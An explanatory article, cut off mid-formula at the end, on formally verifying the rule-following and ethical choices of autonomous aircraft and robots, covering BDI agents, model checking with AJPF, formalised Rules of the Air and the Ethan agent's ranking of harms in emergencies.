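# Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems

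## What does it mean to prove that a machine chooses ethically?

In computer science, formally verifying a machine's ethical choices means writing ethical and legal rules in mathematical logic, then proving that the machine's decision program follows them. The machines are mostly robots, unmanned aircraft and automated vehicles, which act for long stretches without a person approving each step. The field takes its subject matter from machine ethics, the study of ethical reasoning by computers, and its methods from safety engineering. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, computer scientists at Liverpool and later at Manchester who have co-written much of the research, note in *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* that regulators often require formal verification of aircraft software.

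A proof that a machine chooses ethically always concerns a specification, a precise statement in logic of what the program must or must not do. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes formal verification as assessing whether a formal description of a system satisfies such a specification. The researcher therefore proves that the machine's choices conform to certain rules under certain assumptions. The proof does not show that the rules, which people wrote, are good ones.

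Dennis and Fisher place their systems in James Moor's classification of machines. Some machines, such as fitness trackers, merely have an ethical impact. An implicitly ethical system behaves well because its designers built it that way, though its program does no ethical reasoning. An explicitly ethical system chooses actions by evaluating them against ethical criteria that people supplied. A full moral agent would decide its own criteria, and most experts think no existing computer does so to any meaningful extent. Dennis and Fisher conclude that whoever develops or deploys an explicitly ethical system is responsible for making sure its reasoning is ethical.

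### Separating choices from control

Flying an aircraft takes two different kinds of computation. An autopilot keeps measuring and correcting speed, height and heading, working with continuous quantities and differential equations. Choosing another airfield after an engine fault is a discrete decision among a few options. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes a layered design, usually called a hybrid architecture, that separates the two. It has hardware at the bottom, continuous controllers above it and a decision-making program, the agent, on top. Once the agent chooses a destination, the autopilot flies there, and the agent acts again only if the destination changes or something unexpected happens.

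An engineer could instead model the whole aircraft as one hybrid automaton, a state machine in which each state has equations for how the continuous quantities change. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) explain in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* why this scales poorly. To check the automaton, a tool must calculate the range of values each variable can reach in each state, which depends on the values at entry and therefore on the previous state. This makes it hard to check the decision-making states alone, and a change to one part of the automaton can invalidate results for another. The most widely used class of checkable automata also allows only simple combinations of linear inequalities, so a single logical judgement has to be split into a series of artificial transitions.

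In a hybrid architecture, the agent works with much coarser information. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a satellite whose control system registers a thruster fuel pressure of 65.3, while the agent needs only the fact that a thruster is broken. A layer of software between them turns numbers into facts. Most of these facts are yes-or-no, such as whether a reading has crossed its threshold. A program that reacts to a handful of them can encounter only a finite number of situations, which makes exhaustive proof feasible.

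The proof covers only the top layer, so engineers have to examine the controllers and hardware by mathematical analysis, simulation and physical tests. Relying on such a proof also constrains how the top layer is built. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2021) recommends explicit logical rules for high-level decisions in safety-critical systems, and neural networks only for tasks that suit them better, such as classifying images.

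### Beliefs, goals and plans

Most of this work uses a BDI agent, named after the beliefs, desires and intentions that organise its program. These terms come from the philosophy and psychology of human action, but here each one names a data structure. A belief is a stored statement such as "obstacle ahead", which may be incomplete or false. A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal that the agent is currently pursuing. The agent also has a library of plans, which people write in advance for the particular mission and environment (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022, *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*).

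Gwendolen, a programming language that Dennis and her collaborators designed for agents they could verify, gives every plan three parts. The trigger is an event, typically a new goal or belief. The guard is a condition on the agent's beliefs or goals that must hold before the plan can apply. The body lists what the agent then does. Two plans in simplified notation, adapted from an example in Dennis's lecture *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, make a complete toy robot:

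```
goal patrol : believes obstacle  <-  stop
goal patrol : believes path      <-  follow path
```

Both lines have the same trigger, the goal of patrolling, but different guards. On each cycle the robot collects its perceptions, updates its beliefs, picks a plan and carries it out. Both guards can hold at once, in which case the robot takes the plan listed first. If neither guard holds, it does nothing until the next cycle.

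### How model checking works

Most proofs in this field use model checking, an automatic search through every state that a system can reach. In *Verifiable Autonomy*, Fisher and Dennis teach the method with a tiny program that picks a whole number from 1 to 4 at random, then moves it one step at a time towards 2 and halts there. They check that the number is 2 at some point in every run. Testing the program a few times might miss some starting numbers, but model checking covers all four.

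The model checker first lists every possible run: 1 then 2; 2 at once; 3 then 2; and 4, 3, then 2. It then negates the claim, giving "the number is never 2", and turns the negation into a second machine that accepts exactly the runs on which the claim fails. The checker steps through the program and this second machine together, looking for a run that both allow. If it finds one, it returns that run as a counterexample. If the search ends without finding one, this proves that the claim holds on every run. All four runs here reach 2, so the checker finds no counterexample.

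Temporal logic provides the notation for such claims. The formula □p, read "always p", means p holds now and at every later moment. The formula ◇p, read "eventually p", means p holds now or at some later moment. The claim that the number eventually equals 2 is ◇(x = 2), and its negation is □(x ≠ 2). The combined formula □(p → ◇q) means that whenever p holds, q holds then or at some later moment, with no deadline.

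For agents, Dennis and colleagues add operators that refer to the program's own data. B p is true when p follows from the agent's stored beliefs, I p when the agent has the goal p and has selected a plan for it, and A p when the last action to change the environment was the agent's performing p. They used this notation to verify a robot searching rubble for survivors:

□(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

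Whenever the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. This formula does not include the person's actual location, so it would still hold if the robot's belief were false.

The toy robot's rule is "always, if it believes there is an obstacle, it stops", or □(B obstacle → ◇A stop). Its sensors can report an obstacle, a path, both or neither, so there are four possible inputs. The table shows the robot's response to each under the program above and under two faulty versions of it.

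| Perceived | Original program | Stop plan deleted | Path plan listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | does nothing | does nothing | does nothing |
| Obstacle only | stops | does nothing | stops |
| Path only | follows path | follows path | follows path |
| Both | stops | follows path | follows path |

Any of the four inputs may come next, whatever came before. The toy has no memory, so it has only four situations and sixteen possible moves between them. A checker that follows all sixteen covers every run, however long, and the original program passes.

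If the stop plan is deleted, the search soon finds a counterexample in which the robot perceives an obstacle and no path, no guard holds, the robot does nothing, and the same input repeats forever. The counterexample has to be an endless loop because "eventually" sets no deadline, so a finite delay would not refute the property. In a second counterexample, the robot perceives both an obstacle and a path and keeps driving along the path.

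The fault in the last column is more instructive. A tester who puts an obstacle in front of that robot on open floor will always see it stop. The robot fails only when an obstacle and a path appear together, a combination that an exhaustive search cannot miss. Proofs about ethical choice have the same form. The inputs are the options open to the machine and the ethical concerns that each would violate, ranked by seriousness. The property to be proved is that the machine never picks an option when a less bad one is available.

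### Checking the program that will run

Traditional model checking verifies an engineer's model of the software, so a proof may not hold for the software itself if the two differ. Program model checking avoids this problem by running the actual code. Java PathFinder does this for Java programs, using a modified version of the Java virtual machine. Whenever the program reaches a random choice, the tool records it, follows one branch to its end, then backs up and follows the next. Agent Java PathFinder, or AJPF, adds the operators for beliefs, goals and intentions. Gwendolen's interpreter is written in Java, so AJPF can check the agent code, which Luckcuck and colleagues describe as the code that will run in operation.

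According to Fisher and Dennis, AJPF checks typically take minutes or hours, while tools that work on models, such as SPIN and NuSMV, take seconds. *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024) includes the record of a small check on a two-robot rescue team, which verified that the robot acting as medic never believes the statement "bad". AJPF generated 2,055 states, revisited states 210 times, and executed about 117 million Java instructions in 14 seconds before it reported "no errors detected".

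The program's surroundings have to be modelled, because a model checker cannot examine a real motorway. In a manual example of a cruise control for two cars, Dennis lists every perception and message to which the program can react and supplies a random selection of them at every step. AJPF then explores all the selections. Model checking a simple simulation, in which accelerating raises the speed by one unit a step, would add nothing, because the simulation always unfolds the same way and one ordinary run would show everything.

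This random supply is an environment model, meaning the assumptions about inputs and effects under which a proof holds. It assumes very little, so a property proved under it holds in whatever order the perceptions arrive. A failure is harder to interpret, because the sequence that caused it may be impossible on a real road. The search also grows quickly, since twenty independent yes-or-no perceptions allow over a million combinations at each step. Researchers therefore often add assumptions about the world, and a reader of the proof has to know which ones.

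Failed proofs can be as useful as successful ones. Fisher and colleagues tried to prove that a satellite agent would, under suitable conditions, always eventually return to its orbital path. The attempt failed and exposed several bugs. In one, a request to move elsewhere arrived while the satellite was recovering from a broken fuel line, and the agent tried to go to two places at once.

### Verification and validation

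Verification checks that a system meets its specification. Validation checks that the specification is the right one, meaning that the system built to it serves its intended purpose. Luckcuck cites the software engineer Barry Boehm's informal version, in which the question for verification is "Am I building the product right?" and the question for validation is "Am I building the right product?" Model checking addresses only the first question.

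A real robot similar to the toy one illustrates the difference. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) gave a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites a Gwendolen agent whose only plan was to stop when it perceived that an obstacle was too close, then add the belief "stopped". The requirement in English was that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. AJPF cannot express explicit time limits, so "immediately" became "eventually", and they verified the property □(B too_close → ◇B stopped). They acknowledge the approximation, which is substantial when the obstacle is 5 cm away.

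A second weak point is that an "if … then" formula is true whenever its first half is false. If the environment model never reported a close obstacle, this property would pass without testing anything. The environment listing printed in *Safe-ROS* varies only the percept "stopped", so the check is meaningful only if the full environment also supplies "too_close".

The plan itself adds the belief "stopped", so evidence that the wheels halt had to come from elsewhere. Using a model of the software that relays speed commands, Benjumea and colleagues separately proved that it sends only zero speed while a stop request is in force. For validation, they ran the robot in simulation and in a laboratory. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles into its path, and it stopped each time. They also observed that stopping does not guarantee safety, since the robot may stop beside a hazard. No proof about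 the stop plan could have revealed this problem, because the fault would lie in the requirement.

Dennis and Fisher describe a robot that ranked its options by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which they used for testing despite the laws' obvious shortcomings. They verified, for instance, that the robot chose a task violating the third law, on protecting itself, only when every other available task violated the first or second. They did not check whether that order of priorities matched the values of the people the robot would affect.

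## When may an autonomous aircraft break the Rules of the Air?

Pilots must by law follow the Rules of the Air, a public set of rules that cover who gives way to whom, when an aircraft may taxi, and how close it may fly to people and buildings. The manufacturer of an ordinary aircraft can assume that a qualified crew will follow these rules. When software makes the crew's decisions, the manufacturer has to show that the software follows them too. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), Webster, Fisher and colleagues tested whether model checking could supply part of that evidence, and verified an aircraft that sometimes deliberately breaks one of the rules.

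### Three rules in logic

The UK rules then ran to about 15,000 words, and Webster and colleagues chose three of them. They avoided rules about specific heights and distances, which their model did not contain, and they wanted at least two rules that could conflict. Their choices, in English:

1. When two aircraft approach head-on, or nearly so, and might collide, each turns right.
2. Near an aerodrome, an aircraft makes all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
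3. An aircraft does not taxi without permission.

In slightly simplified notation, the formulas are:

```
1.  □(objectIsApproaching → direction = right)
2.  □((changeHeading ∧ nearAerodrome ∧ ¬toldOtherwise
       ∧ ¬objectIsApproaching) → ¬(direction = right))
3.  □(taxiing → haveTaxiClearance)
```

The first two rules conflict when an aircraft near an aerodrome needs to change heading and meets another aircraft head-on, because one requires a right turn and the other a left turn. The condition ¬objectIsApproaching in the second formula gives priority to avoiding the collision. This choice is sensible, but the people translating the rule made it, not the machine. They also reduced "told otherwise" to a single yes-or-no fact, although the instruction could come from a controller, a ground signal or the pattern of other traffic.

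Webster and colleagues first modelled the aircraft as a set of simple reactions, written in the SPIN model checker's language. A sensor unit and a navigation manager sent alerts at arbitrary times, and the decision-maker responded. SPIN verified each rule in milliseconds. More recently, *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) applies SPIN, along with other tools, to collision-avoidance software for drones.

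The second version was a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans. AJPF took minutes to hours to check a single rule, but Webster and colleagues could now distinguish an aircraft that is taxiing from one that intends to taxi or believes it is taxiing. The formulas now referred to the agent's beliefs, so the head-on rule became □(B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right)).

This formula may be too weak to catch an agent that ignores the sensor's warning. In the avoidance plan that Webster and colleagues print, the agent records the direction "right" and then adds the belief objectIsApproaching. If no other plan adds that belief, an agent that ignored the warning would never hold it, and would pass the check.

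Checking the formula can still reveal an agent that starts the correct turn and then abandons it. Webster and colleagues deliberately introduced this fault. Their agent normally gave an approaching aircraft priority over a request to change heading. They removed the priority, so the agent handled both requests in sequence, turning right to avoid the other aircraft and then left because it was near an aerodrome. They found the fault when they used AJPF to check the head-on rule.

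A companion technical report, *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), contains an accidental error in the taxi rule for an earlier, 36-plan agent. A stray negation makes the formula forbid the agent to taxi when it believes it has clearance. The conference paper gives the correct formula, and the slip is probably only typographical, but catching such slips is part of validation.

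In the technical report, Webster and colleagues also dropped the assumption of a perfect sensor and modelled one that correctly identifies an oncoming aircraft 95% of the time. Using PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, they found that the aircraft responded correctly on only 87% of the possible paths. A single missed warning fails a whole path, which would explain why the figure is below 95%.

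### Turning left on purpose

Suppose that one aircraft meets another head-on and the other's left wing drops, which suggests that it is about to turn left. Its left is the first aircraft's right, so if the first aircraft obeys the rule and turns right, both will move to the same side. Webster and colleagues argue that a rational pilot would turn left.

They rewrote the sensor unit to report the other aircraft's apparent intention along with the warning, and gave the agent extra plans. It now turned left if the other aircraft seemed to be turning left, and right if the other seemed to be turning right or gave no sign. This agent violates the original head-on formula, so they replaced that formula with three, one for each case. The one they print is:

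□(B objectIsApproaching ∧ B intention(right) → B direction(right))

AJPF verified all three, along with the aerodrome and taxi rules.

The regulation requires each aircraft to turn right, but the new specification, taken literally, requires a left turn in one of the three cases. A proof that the agent meets the specification therefore also proves that it will break the regulation whenever that case arises.

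Webster and colleagues reply that no conflict exists in practice, because a human pilot would be expected to do the same. They appeal to airmanship, the judgement of a competent pilot, which includes knowing when following a written rule would make things worse. They read a rule of the form "in situation A, do B" as implicitly meaning "in situation A, do B unless doing so is likely to cause a serious problem".

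The law supports them more than they claim. Albcontrol's *ENR 1 General rules and procedures* (2023), an official Albanian publication, reproduces the common European clause, which lets the pilot in command depart from the rules when this is "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety". The UK's Air Navigation Order, in the part headed *Prohibited behaviour, directives, rules, powers and penalties*, permits departures "to the extent necessary" to avoid immediate danger. The pilot in command must then report to the authorities in writing within ten days.

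Under the same article of the UK order, the Rules do not excuse anyone who neglects the precautions required by ordinary aviation practice. This is the closest the text comes to airmanship, and it discourages rigid obedience to the Rules. An operator whose aircraft turned right into an avoidable collision could not rely on the head-on rule alone. That rule has hardly changed since the 2011 study. *SERA.3210 Right-of-way*, the current text from the UK regulator, the CAA, has "heading" where *The Rules of the Air Regulations 2007* had "course".

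The agent's exception is nevertheless wider than the legal one. Both legal clauses require necessity, while the agent checks only whether the other aircraft appears to be turning left. The 2011 model contains no distances, so the agent turns left whether the other aircraft is three miles or three hundred feet away. At three miles, a left turn may well be prudent, but it would be hard to call it absolutely necessary. To show that the agent departs from the rule only when the law allows, one would need to verify a further property that ties the left turn to immediate danger.

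Writing the general exception into the formula would not solve this. An agent that always believed right turns to be dangerous would satisfy the rule "if an object is approaching, and the agent does not believe that a right turn is dangerous, it turns right" without ever turning right. It is hard to specify when the agent may form that belief. Webster and colleagues avoided this difficulty by naming one observable trigger, so their proof covers only one of the many exceptions that a good pilot might recognise.

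Exceptions also make it harder for pilots to predict what other aircraft will do. If the wing dropped because of a gust, and the other pilot then turns right as the rule requires, the agent's left turn puts both aircraft on the same side. Thomas Dubot, of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, drafted eight rules for autonomous aircraft in *Integrating civil unmanned aircraft operating autonomously in non-segregated airspace* (2012). The rules require predictable behaviour unless every planned option conflicts with higher-ranked rules on protecting people, obeying authorised personnel and protecting property. Dubot acknowledges that these exceptions allow unpredictable behaviour. His last rule requires a complete record of the aircraft's actions, which an operator would need to write the ten-day report.

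### Twenty-three properties

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014), Webster, Cameron and colleagues applied the method to a much more complete aircraft, which existed only in a flight simulator. Its agent managed a whole mission, from the ramp at one airport to the ramp at another. The agent polled seven subsystems in turn, including the fuel sensors, the route planner and the link to air traffic control. Polling stopped the subsystems from flooding the agent with messages and reduced the number of states that AJPF had to search.

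*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* verifies 23 properties. Eight came from the Rules of the Air, and the other fifteen came from interviews with experts about airmanship, which the Rules do not define.

| Source | Subject | Properties | What the formulas require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Avoiding other aircraft | 3 | After detecting an intruder, the agent eventually enters its emergency-avoidance phase |
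| Rules | Clearance | 1 | It taxies, lines up or takes off only if it believes it has clearance |
| Rules | Minimum distances, from sensor alerts | 2 | A 500-foot or 1,000-foot alert in flight eventually leads to emergency avoidance |
| Rules | Weather | 1 | It stays at the ramp if the destination is in a control zone, has poor visibility or low cloud, and cannot be reached by radio |
| Rules | Minimum distance, from positions | 1 | It never believes that another aircraft is within 500 feet |
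| Airmanship | Paying attention | 7 | It keeps polling each of the seven subsystems |
| Airmanship | Mission | 2 | It pursues the mission until completion, then stops |
| Airmanship | Fuel checks | 3 | It has a fuel reading when it orders the taxi, cruise or approach route |
| Airmanship | Airspace notices | 2 | A notice affecting the route leads to a diversion |
| Airmanship | Old fuel readings | 1 | It eventually deletes every fuel reading |

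Webster and colleagues again describe airmanship as sometimes requiring a pilot to break a written rule, but none of the fifteen properties requires the agent to break one, and the left turn of 2011 is not among them. The formulas express the routine diligence of a good pilot, but only weakly. "The commander must pay attention to instructions from air traffic control" becomes □◇B polled(atc), meaning that at every moment a poll of the radio link is either happening or still to come. An agent could satisfy this by polling once an hour, or by polling constantly and ignoring the replies. The fuel checks require the agent to have a reading when it sets off, but they are satisfied even if the reading shows an almost empty tank.

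The head-on rule also lost its requirement to turn right. Its formula now requires only that an agent that believes there is an intruder eventually enter the emergency-avoidance phase. Webster and colleagues consider this adequate because the route planner then calculates a path to the right. That may be true of their planner, but it is an assumption, because the proof does not cover the planner. They openly make similar assumptions about the sensors and the flight control system.

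Some rules also need a deadline. Webster and colleagues cite the rule that an aircraft must clear the landing area as soon as possible after landing, and suggest using a model checker that can handle explicit times.

### Proving a distance of 500 feet

Most of these proofs model the environment as a set of alerts. The sensor either reports an intruder or does not, and the model contains no positions or speeds. A rule about distance therefore needs a different environment. In *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation* (2012), Webster, Cameron and colleagues built one from a recorded flight in the simulator. The 2014 study repeats the proof for one of its 23 properties.

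The low-flying rule forbids flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure. A separate rule forbids flying close enough to another aircraft to create a danger of collision, but sets no minimum distance. Webster and colleagues took 500 feet as a reasonable minimum between aircraft too. The property is □¬B separationUnsafe, meaning that the agent never believes separation is unsafe. The environment adds the belief separationUnsafe exactly when the modelled distance falls below 500 feet, so within the model this belief is always correct.

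In the modelled encounter, an intruder flies straight at the unmanned aircraft at the same height and never reacts. When the intruder comes within sensor range, the agent orders a right turn, and the aircraft turns back once the danger has passed. With the sensor range fixed at 20,000 feet, there is only one possible run. Webster and colleagues concede that checking it resembles testing, although they point out that AJPF examines every step. They then varied the range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps, and the property held in all 1,001 cases.

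The flight simulator reproduces the aircraft's dynamics in much more detail than the model does. At the full sensor range, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model and 820 feet in the simulator. The modelled aircraft changed heading instantly, while the simulated one turned at 0.83 degrees a second. Adding this turn rate to the model reduced its closest approach to 929 feet, still 109 feet more than in the simulator, and the property again held for every range.

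The rule still holds despite the discrepancy, but with a smaller margin than the proof implies. In the first model, cutting the sensor range to 16,700 feet reduced the closest approach from 1,129 to 944 feet. If the simulated aircraft lost the same 185 feet, it would pass at about 635 feet. This is a rough estimate for a single intruder on a single course.

A more realistic environment can also make a proof less general, because the proof covers only the encounters included in that environment. If no aircraft in it approached head-on, AJPF would never examine the agent's avoidance plans. Webster and colleagues therefore recommend using several environments, from abstract to detailed.

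### A bug that test flights missed

Some properties failed when Webster and colleagues first checked them. They describe one case in detail, the requirement that the agent eventually deletes every fuel reading:

□(B fuel(level, L, N) → ◇¬B fuel(level, L, N))

L is the amount of fuel, and N is the number of the message that reported it. An agent that kept an old reading would believe in two fuel levels at once and might use the higher one to approve a route for which it had too little fuel.

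AJPF reported a violation after 28 states and nearly six minutes. A more detailed trace showed the aircraft parked at Sumburgh airport at the end of its mission, still holding a fuel reading of 200 litres. The agent received fuel readings at three points in the mission but deleted them at only two. Webster and colleagues found that it failed to delete the reading when planning the first taxi, and they added the deletion to the plan responsible. The repeat check took almost two hours, covered 365 states and found no errors.

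Simulated flights had not revealed the bug, because the aircraft always carried enough fuel for the scenario. Finding it is the most persuasive argument for the method in these studies, because the fault was real, the developers did not know about it, and it could have mattered in flight.

### Newer formalisations of air rules

In these studies, the agent's sensors supply the judgement that another aircraft is "head-on". *Interpretation and Formalization of the Right-of-Way Rules* (Carreño, Moscato and colleagues, 2022) defines the term under the equivalent US rules. Two aircraft meet head-on, or nearly so, when each is ahead of the other, their directions differ by 180 degrees give or take a threshold, and they would pass within a set distance if neither turned. An earlier formalisation required exactly opposite directions on a single line, which excluded the "or nearly so" cases.

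Carreño and colleagues let the user set the thresholds. They used a proof assistant, software that checks each step of a mathematical argument, to prove that two aircraft can never both have right of way, whatever the thresholds. They also proved that when two aircraft converge, their left and right positions determine which one gives way only until one crosses the other's path. Their formalisation covers two aircraft at a time and omits the rule on aircraft in distress, one of the main exceptions to the usual order of priority.

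More recent work writes some priorities and exceptions directly into the logic. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) expresses radio procedures as formulas that software checks during operations. One gives priority to the collision-avoidance system on board. While the system is advising the pilot how to avoid another aircraft, the controller must not order a descent:

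□(ra_active(a) → ¬Says(atc, cmd_descend(a, ℓ)))

Here a is the aircraft and ℓ is the level it would descend to. The trigger is a signal from a known device, which is much easier to verify than a belief about another pilot's intention. Other formulas set time limits, such as how long the pilot has to repeat an instruction back.

*LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) specifies in advance which kind of requirement may be relaxed. A language model translates a drone operator's instructions into temporal logic. In one simulation, the drone could not reach its goal within 20 time units and also avoid an obstacle. The software extended the deadline as little as possible and did not relax the obstacle rule. Both requirements were mission instructions, so extending the deadline broke no air law.

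*Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) addresses uncertainty about whether a drone is following a rule. Its system, ProMis, estimates how well a mission satisfies local regulations when maps and sensor data are unreliable.

Regulators could also remove the need for some exceptions by changing the rules. Dubot cites an estimate that only 30% of the regulations for crewed aviation apply unchanged to unmanned aircraft, and mentions that small drones could be required to yield to crewed aircraft. In September 2024 the US research alliance ASSURE completed *Propose UAS Right-of-Way Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations and Safety*, a report marked as awaiting review by the Federal Aviation Administration. If regulators adopt such rules, engineers will have to rewrite the affected formulas and repeat the proofs.

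## How does an unmanned aircraft choose among bad options in an emergency?

The agent that turned left in 2011 could do so only because its programmers had imagined that situation and written a plan for it, and no plan library covers every emergency. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) introduced Ethan, an agent language for aircraft that have run out of ready-made plans. A separate planner proposes new courses of action, each of which may harm something, and the Ethan agent takes the least bad one according to a ranking supplied by people. The journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), reports that the agent provably chooses the most ethical available plan, but only "to the best of its beliefs".

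### When the ordinary plans run out

Ethan extends Gwendolen, and in normal operation an Ethan agent behaves like any other Gwendolen agent. Dennis and colleagues assume that the agent's existing plans are ethically acceptable and already verified to comply with the Rules of the Air. The agent reasons about ethics only when no plan applies or when a plan it has tried does not seem to be working.

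The agent recognises failed plans by recording which plans it has used for each goal, and it never uses a plan twice for the same goal. When no plans are left, it sends the planner its current goal and a list of the ethical concerns that matter in the situation. The planner returns new plans, each labelled with the concerns it might violate. The agent adds these to its library and tries the least bad one. If that fails, it tries the least bad of the rest.

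According to Dennis and Fisher (2018) in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, an aircraft in exceptional circumstances may need artificial intelligence techniques such as planning or learning, which are inherently hard to verify. In Ethan, a small, checkable program therefore runs after them. The planner can be as complicated as its designers like, provided that its labels are right.

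Dennis and colleagues also considered sending the ranking to the planner and letting it return the single best plan. They decided against this because it would reveal the aircraft's ethical policy, which might be undesirable. Keeping the comparison inside the agent also allows AJPF to check it.

An earlier design, Ronald Arkin's ethical governor for autonomous weapons, intercepts a proposed use of lethal force and vetoes it if it breaks any constraint. A veto works when doing nothing is safe, but if an aircraft's brakes have failed, rejecting every manoeuvre means rolling straight ahead. Ethan therefore treats ethical concerns as soft constraints, which the agent may violate when it has no better option.

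### Concerns, contexts and policies

An ethical concern is something the agent should avoid violating, such as "do not harm people". A concern this abstract does not specify which manoeuvres an aircraft should avoid. Moving ten metres to the left, for example, may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but nobody when it is in the air. Dennis and colleagues therefore attach each concrete concern to a context, which in Ethan is a phase of flight such as lining up for take-off or avoiding a collision.

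An ethical policy ranks the concerns by how bad it is to violate each. Dennis and colleagues write E(c, φ, i) to mean that in context c, the concern φ has rank i, where a higher rank means a more serious violation. The ranks give only an order, so violating a concern of rank 4 is worse than violating one of rank 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Two concerns can share a rank.

Dennis and colleagues propose a general policy that treats damage to property as least serious, followed by damage to the aircraft itself, harm to animals and harm to people. They describe the policy for each context as a refinement of this general one, but their examples depart from it. When the brakes fail, they rank damage to the unmanned aircraft as less serious than damage to airport hardware. The difference doesn't affect any choice in their scenarios, but it suggests that they wrote the specific rankings by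 hand instead of deriving them from the general policy.

### Comparing two plans

To compare two plans, the aircraft starts at the highest rank and counts the concerns of that rank that each plan may violate. If the counts differ, the plan with fewer violations is more ethical. If they are equal, the aircraft moves down a rank and counts again. Plans that match at every rank are equally ethical.

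In symbols, let nₖ(p) be the number of concerns of rank k that plan p may violate. Then p is more ethical than q exactly when there is some rank i for which:

```
nᵢ(p) < nᵢ(q),  and  nₖ(p) = nₖ(q) for every k > i
```

This is a lexicographic order. It works like alphabetical order, where later letters matter only if the earlier ones are the same, so no number of minor violations can outweigh a single more serious one.

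The definition printed in 2013 is harder to follow, partly because of a slip. It calls the sets of concerns violated by the two plans S1 and S2, and gives two alternative conditions under which the plan with set S1 is more ethical. One condition requires some concern in S2 to outrank every concern in S2, which is impossible because that concern would have to outrank itself. Dennis and colleagues almost certainly meant that some concern in S2 outranks every concern in S1, so that the S2 plan's worst violation is worse than any violation by the S1 plan. The slip is harmless because the other condition, the rank-by-rank count, already covers this case.

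Dennis restated the order in a 2023 lecture by setting aside the concerns that both plans violate. The plan whose worst remaining violation is more serious is the worse plan. If these violations are equally serious, the plan that violates more concerns in total is worse.

The two versions agree whenever every concern has its own rank, but they can disagree when concerns share one. Suppose plan A risks one concern of rank 3 and two of rank 1, while plan B risks a different concern of rank 3 and one of rank 2. The 2013 order prefers A, because the plans tie at rank 3 and only B has a violation at rank 2. The lecture's version prefers B, because it risks two violations and A risks three. The lecture slide is probably an informal summary, but if an engineer programmed one version and verified the other, the proof would fail.

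### Three emergencies

Dennis and colleagues developed three scenarios from discussions with a retired Royal Air Force fast-jet navigator and a private pilot. The table gives the rank of every concern that each emergency plan may violate.

| Emergency | Plan | Concerns at risk, with ranks | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake failure | Turn left | Airport hardware (2), own aircraft (1) | Chosen |
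| | Turn right | People (3), own aircraft (1) | |
| | Continue straight on | Manned aircraft (4) | |
| Erratic intruder | Turn left | Turn-right rule (2) | Chosen first |
| | Return to base | Other aircraft (4) | Chosen second |
| | Emergency landing | Other aircraft (4), objects on the ground (3), 500-foot rule (2) | |
| Low fuel | Land on an empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), 500-foot rule (2) | Chosen |
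| | Land in a field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), 500-foot rule (2), own aircraft (1) | |
| | Land in a field with people | People (5), 500-foot rule (2) | |

In the brake-failure scenario, the aircraft is lining up on a runway while a manned aircraft crosses ahead of it. There are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right. The agent's ordinary take-off plans apply only while it believes that all is well, so once it believes the brakes have failed, it calls the planner. Going straight on would violate only one concern, but it is the most serious of all. The agent instead turns left, which violates two lesser concerns, sacrificing some lights and possibly the aircraft.

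In the intruder scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on, perhaps flown by someone malicious or badly trained. The agent follows its existing plan and turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but after a brief wait the sensor still detects an intruder ahead. The agent has no other plan for avoiding a collision, so the planner supplies three: turn left, make an emergency landing, or return to base. The agent turns left, breaking the turn-right rule, but the intruder matches that turn too. Both remaining plans risk a collision with an aircraft, but the emergency landing also risks two other violations, so the agent successfully returns to base.

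Unlike the 2011 agent, this one turns left because the legal manoeuvre, a right turn, has failed and the other options are worse. It doesn't have to work out what the other pilot intends, but it loses time trying the right turn first.

In the low-fuel scenario, the agent cannot find a safe landing site and must choose among a field with people, a field with power lines, and a road. The agent first rules out the field with people, because landing there has the highest-ranked violation. The other two sites tie at rank 4, because both risk damage to critical infrastructure. Only the field with power lines has a violation at rank 3, so the agent chooses the road.

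The program listing for the brake failure gives the unmanned aircraft rank 4, airport hardware 3, people 2 and the manned aircraft 1, the reverse of the ranks in the text. An agent that combined these numbers with the published plan order would drive straight at the manned aircraft. A different convention, in which 1 is most serious, would not explain the reversal, because the listing for the intruder agrees with the text. Under that convention, the agent facing the intruder would return to base before it tried turning left, which is not what Dennis and colleagues describe. The error may exist only in print, but it shows how easily reversing a scale can make a safe policy dangerous.

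### What the model checker proved

The property language of AJPF has no terms for ethics, so Dennis and colleagues made Ethan store extra beliefs about which plans apply, which ones it has tried, and which concerns each plan violates. They used these beliefs to define two statements. The statement concern(φ) is true when the agent's selected plan violates φ, and others_violate(L) is true when every plan the agent has not yet tried violates at least one concern in the list L.

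They then verified four properties of the intruder scenario. Here, φ₁ is the turn-right rule, φ₂ is the 500-foot rule, φ₃ is not colliding with objects on the ground, and φ₄ is not colliding with aircraft.

```
□(B concern(φ₁) → B others_violate([φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄]))
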